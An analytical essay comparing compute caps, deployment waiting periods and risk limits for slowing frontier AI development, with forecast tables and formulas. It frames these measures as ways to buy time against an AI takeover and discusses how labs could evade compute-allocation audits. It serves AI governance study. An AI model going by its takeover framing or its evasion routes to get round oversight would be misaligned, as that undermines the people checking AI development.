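The AI Futures Project prefers to limit capability research directly. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and research that doesn't add to capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid acceleration of AI by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

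Capping the share of compute a lab spends on research delays the lab only temporarily, because its total stock of chips keeps growing. If that stock doubles every six months, a lab that cuts research from 66% to 15% of its compute will be back to its original amount of research compute after about 13 months.

Gan's model gives a second estimate. In it, research speed varies with the square root of research compute, so a lab that halves its research compute still works at 71% of its former speed. Growth in compute alone doubles research speed every 12 months. A lab that puts *x*% of its compute into capability research then reaches the top level of ability after this many months:

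12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 50))

The second row of the table is Gan's own example. The last two rows apply the same formula to a 15% cap and to the 5% that would remain after the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety.

| Share of compute for capability research | Months to the top level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | None |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 months |
| 15% | 25.4 | 7.4 months |
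| 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 months |

For a lab that started at 66% and reached the top level in the same 18 months, a 15% cap would cause a delay of about 9 months, fairly close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. The agreement only mildly supports either figure, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project. The formula also depends on the lab's compute continuing to grow. With no growth, halving the research share would delay the lab by 7.5 months instead of 4.1.

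With customers already paying for extra safety research, Gan estimates that each percentage point taken from capability research delays reaching the top level by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. A lab could therefore move two or three percentage points to safety research with about the same delay as one short pause. Only large reallocations would cause delays of many months.

Lifland and Dean slightly prefer compute caps to waiting periods but would ideally have both (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). A cap slows research immediately because a lab loses most of its research chips on the first day. A two-month waiting period has little effect while models improve slowly, because a two-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. It has more effect later, when AI research progresses faster.

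Which works better also depends on how much of today's acceleration comes from AI's own work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overestimated AI's contribution. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and those chips cause part of the acceleration. Allowing for this reduces AI's share from 80% to less than half. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Cutting research compute from 66% of a lab's total compute to 15% would then roughly halve the speed of software progress, even if the researchers and their AI assistants worked as much as before. A cap would probably reduce the AI assistants' work too, since they run on the same chips.

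Caps and minimum shares work only if somebody can check how a lab uses its compute. A lab could label capability research as safety research, or run it on chips it hasn't reported. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland points out that a waiting period has the same weakness, because a lab could secretly use its new model on unmonitored chips. Under the proposed remedy, labs would log every job, publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor verify the figures.

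*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the website version of the proposal, suggests that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a lab reporting 15% could be using 21%. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count towards the cap, which closes a loophole but also discourages some useful safety research. Publishing the figures would itself cause almost no delay. A company could at least do that voluntarily, and rivals could then see whether it was pacing as it claimed.

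### A limit on risk instead of speed

A cap on compute makes the delay fairly predictable but leaves the amount of safety uncertain. A limit on risk does the opposite. If a lab may not exceed a 1% chance of catastrophe per month, it has to wait until its safety research has made the next model safe enough, however long that takes.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the same borrowed judgments to estimate the delay. Without any new safety knowledge, the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as a risk limit of close to 1% a month allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times to meet that limit, which would take more than 17 months even if the lab used all its compute for safety.

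The lab can do much of this while it builds the model. In the approach Gan favours, the lab first does only safety research and then follows its original development plan. Compute grows in the meantime, so the plan takes a smaller share of it. A lab that started a year late would need one-eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, leaving the rest for safety and customers. Customers lose least in the version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research alone. Every later ability then arrives 7.5 months late, and customers lose about 4% of the service's value over five years.

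This result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan notes nobody has measured. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can both stay within the risk limit and keep the delay under 12 months. A government that had promised both would have to break one promise, and it wouldn't know which until the research was well under way.

### How much the estimates depend on their assumptions

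Changing one assumption can move the forecasts by more than any of these safeguards would. ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large model. A lab learns fairly quickly whether such a prediction was right, so AI can learn this skill from feedback. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything valuable, which is much harder to check.

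In ronbodkin's version, AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast as at the first, and the second milestone arrives in February 2029. If both skills improved at the faster rate, it would arrive in June 2027, close to the AI Futures date. That 20-month difference is longer than the delay of about a year that Larsen and Dean estimated for the strictest cap they assessed.

An error in the forecast date for the milestone wouldn't make the estimated delays equally wrong, because the forecasts with and without the safeguard would both move. The delays would still change, though. If AI learned good judgment slowly, human researchers would remain important for longer, so a lab would lose less by using a slightly older AI. But the lab would also go through more waiting periods before the milestone.

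Models that leave out feedback from AI give a different ranking of the measures. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods come from compute used for experiments and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast, so every future level takes twice as long to reach. A 14-day waiting period that didn't affect compute would cause no delay in such a model. METR's findings at Anthropic make it hard to believe that AI contributes nothing to its own development, but the effect of a short wait could be smaller than the AI Futures Project estimates.

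A delay in reaching a milestone can also make later progress faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's long-term plan, which would pause software progress around 2030 under a deal between the United States and China while the stock of chips kept growing. The group estimates that ten times as much compute makes the final acceleration about five times as fast. If the deal broke down after compute had grown a hundredfold, an acceleration that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. People would have had several more years to prepare, but they would have lost most of the time to watch dangerous AI develop and correct their mistakes.

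The same problem would arise on a smaller scale if a government suddenly lifted a 15% cap on the share of compute used for research. A lab that went straight back to 66% would have more than four times as much research compute. By the group's rule of thumb, it would advance nearly three times as fast. Raising the cap gradually would avoid the jump. A waiting period carries less of this risk because the lab doesn't build up a large stock of idle chips.

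The models are most useful for comparing measures and checking whether a claim is plausible. Given their results, it is hard to argue that a 14-day wait would delay development by years, or that a lab could cut its capability research by three-quarters with little slowdown. Their predicted dates are much less reliable, and they can't be used to establish how much safer a delay would make people, because that depends on a productivity figure that Gan had to infer from other people's judgments.

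Nobody has yet checked any of these estimates against a real slowdown, and Anthropic's delayed run offers a first chance to do so. If the AI Futures estimate is right, the January model will arrive late, but the lab will be nearly back on schedule within a generation or two. If Anthropic is still about six weeks behind where it would have been by then, the estimate left out something important. Release dates vary too much to distinguish a three-day delay from a ten-day one, but researchers might be able to distinguish either from a 42-day delay if Anthropic published its pre-delay schedule.
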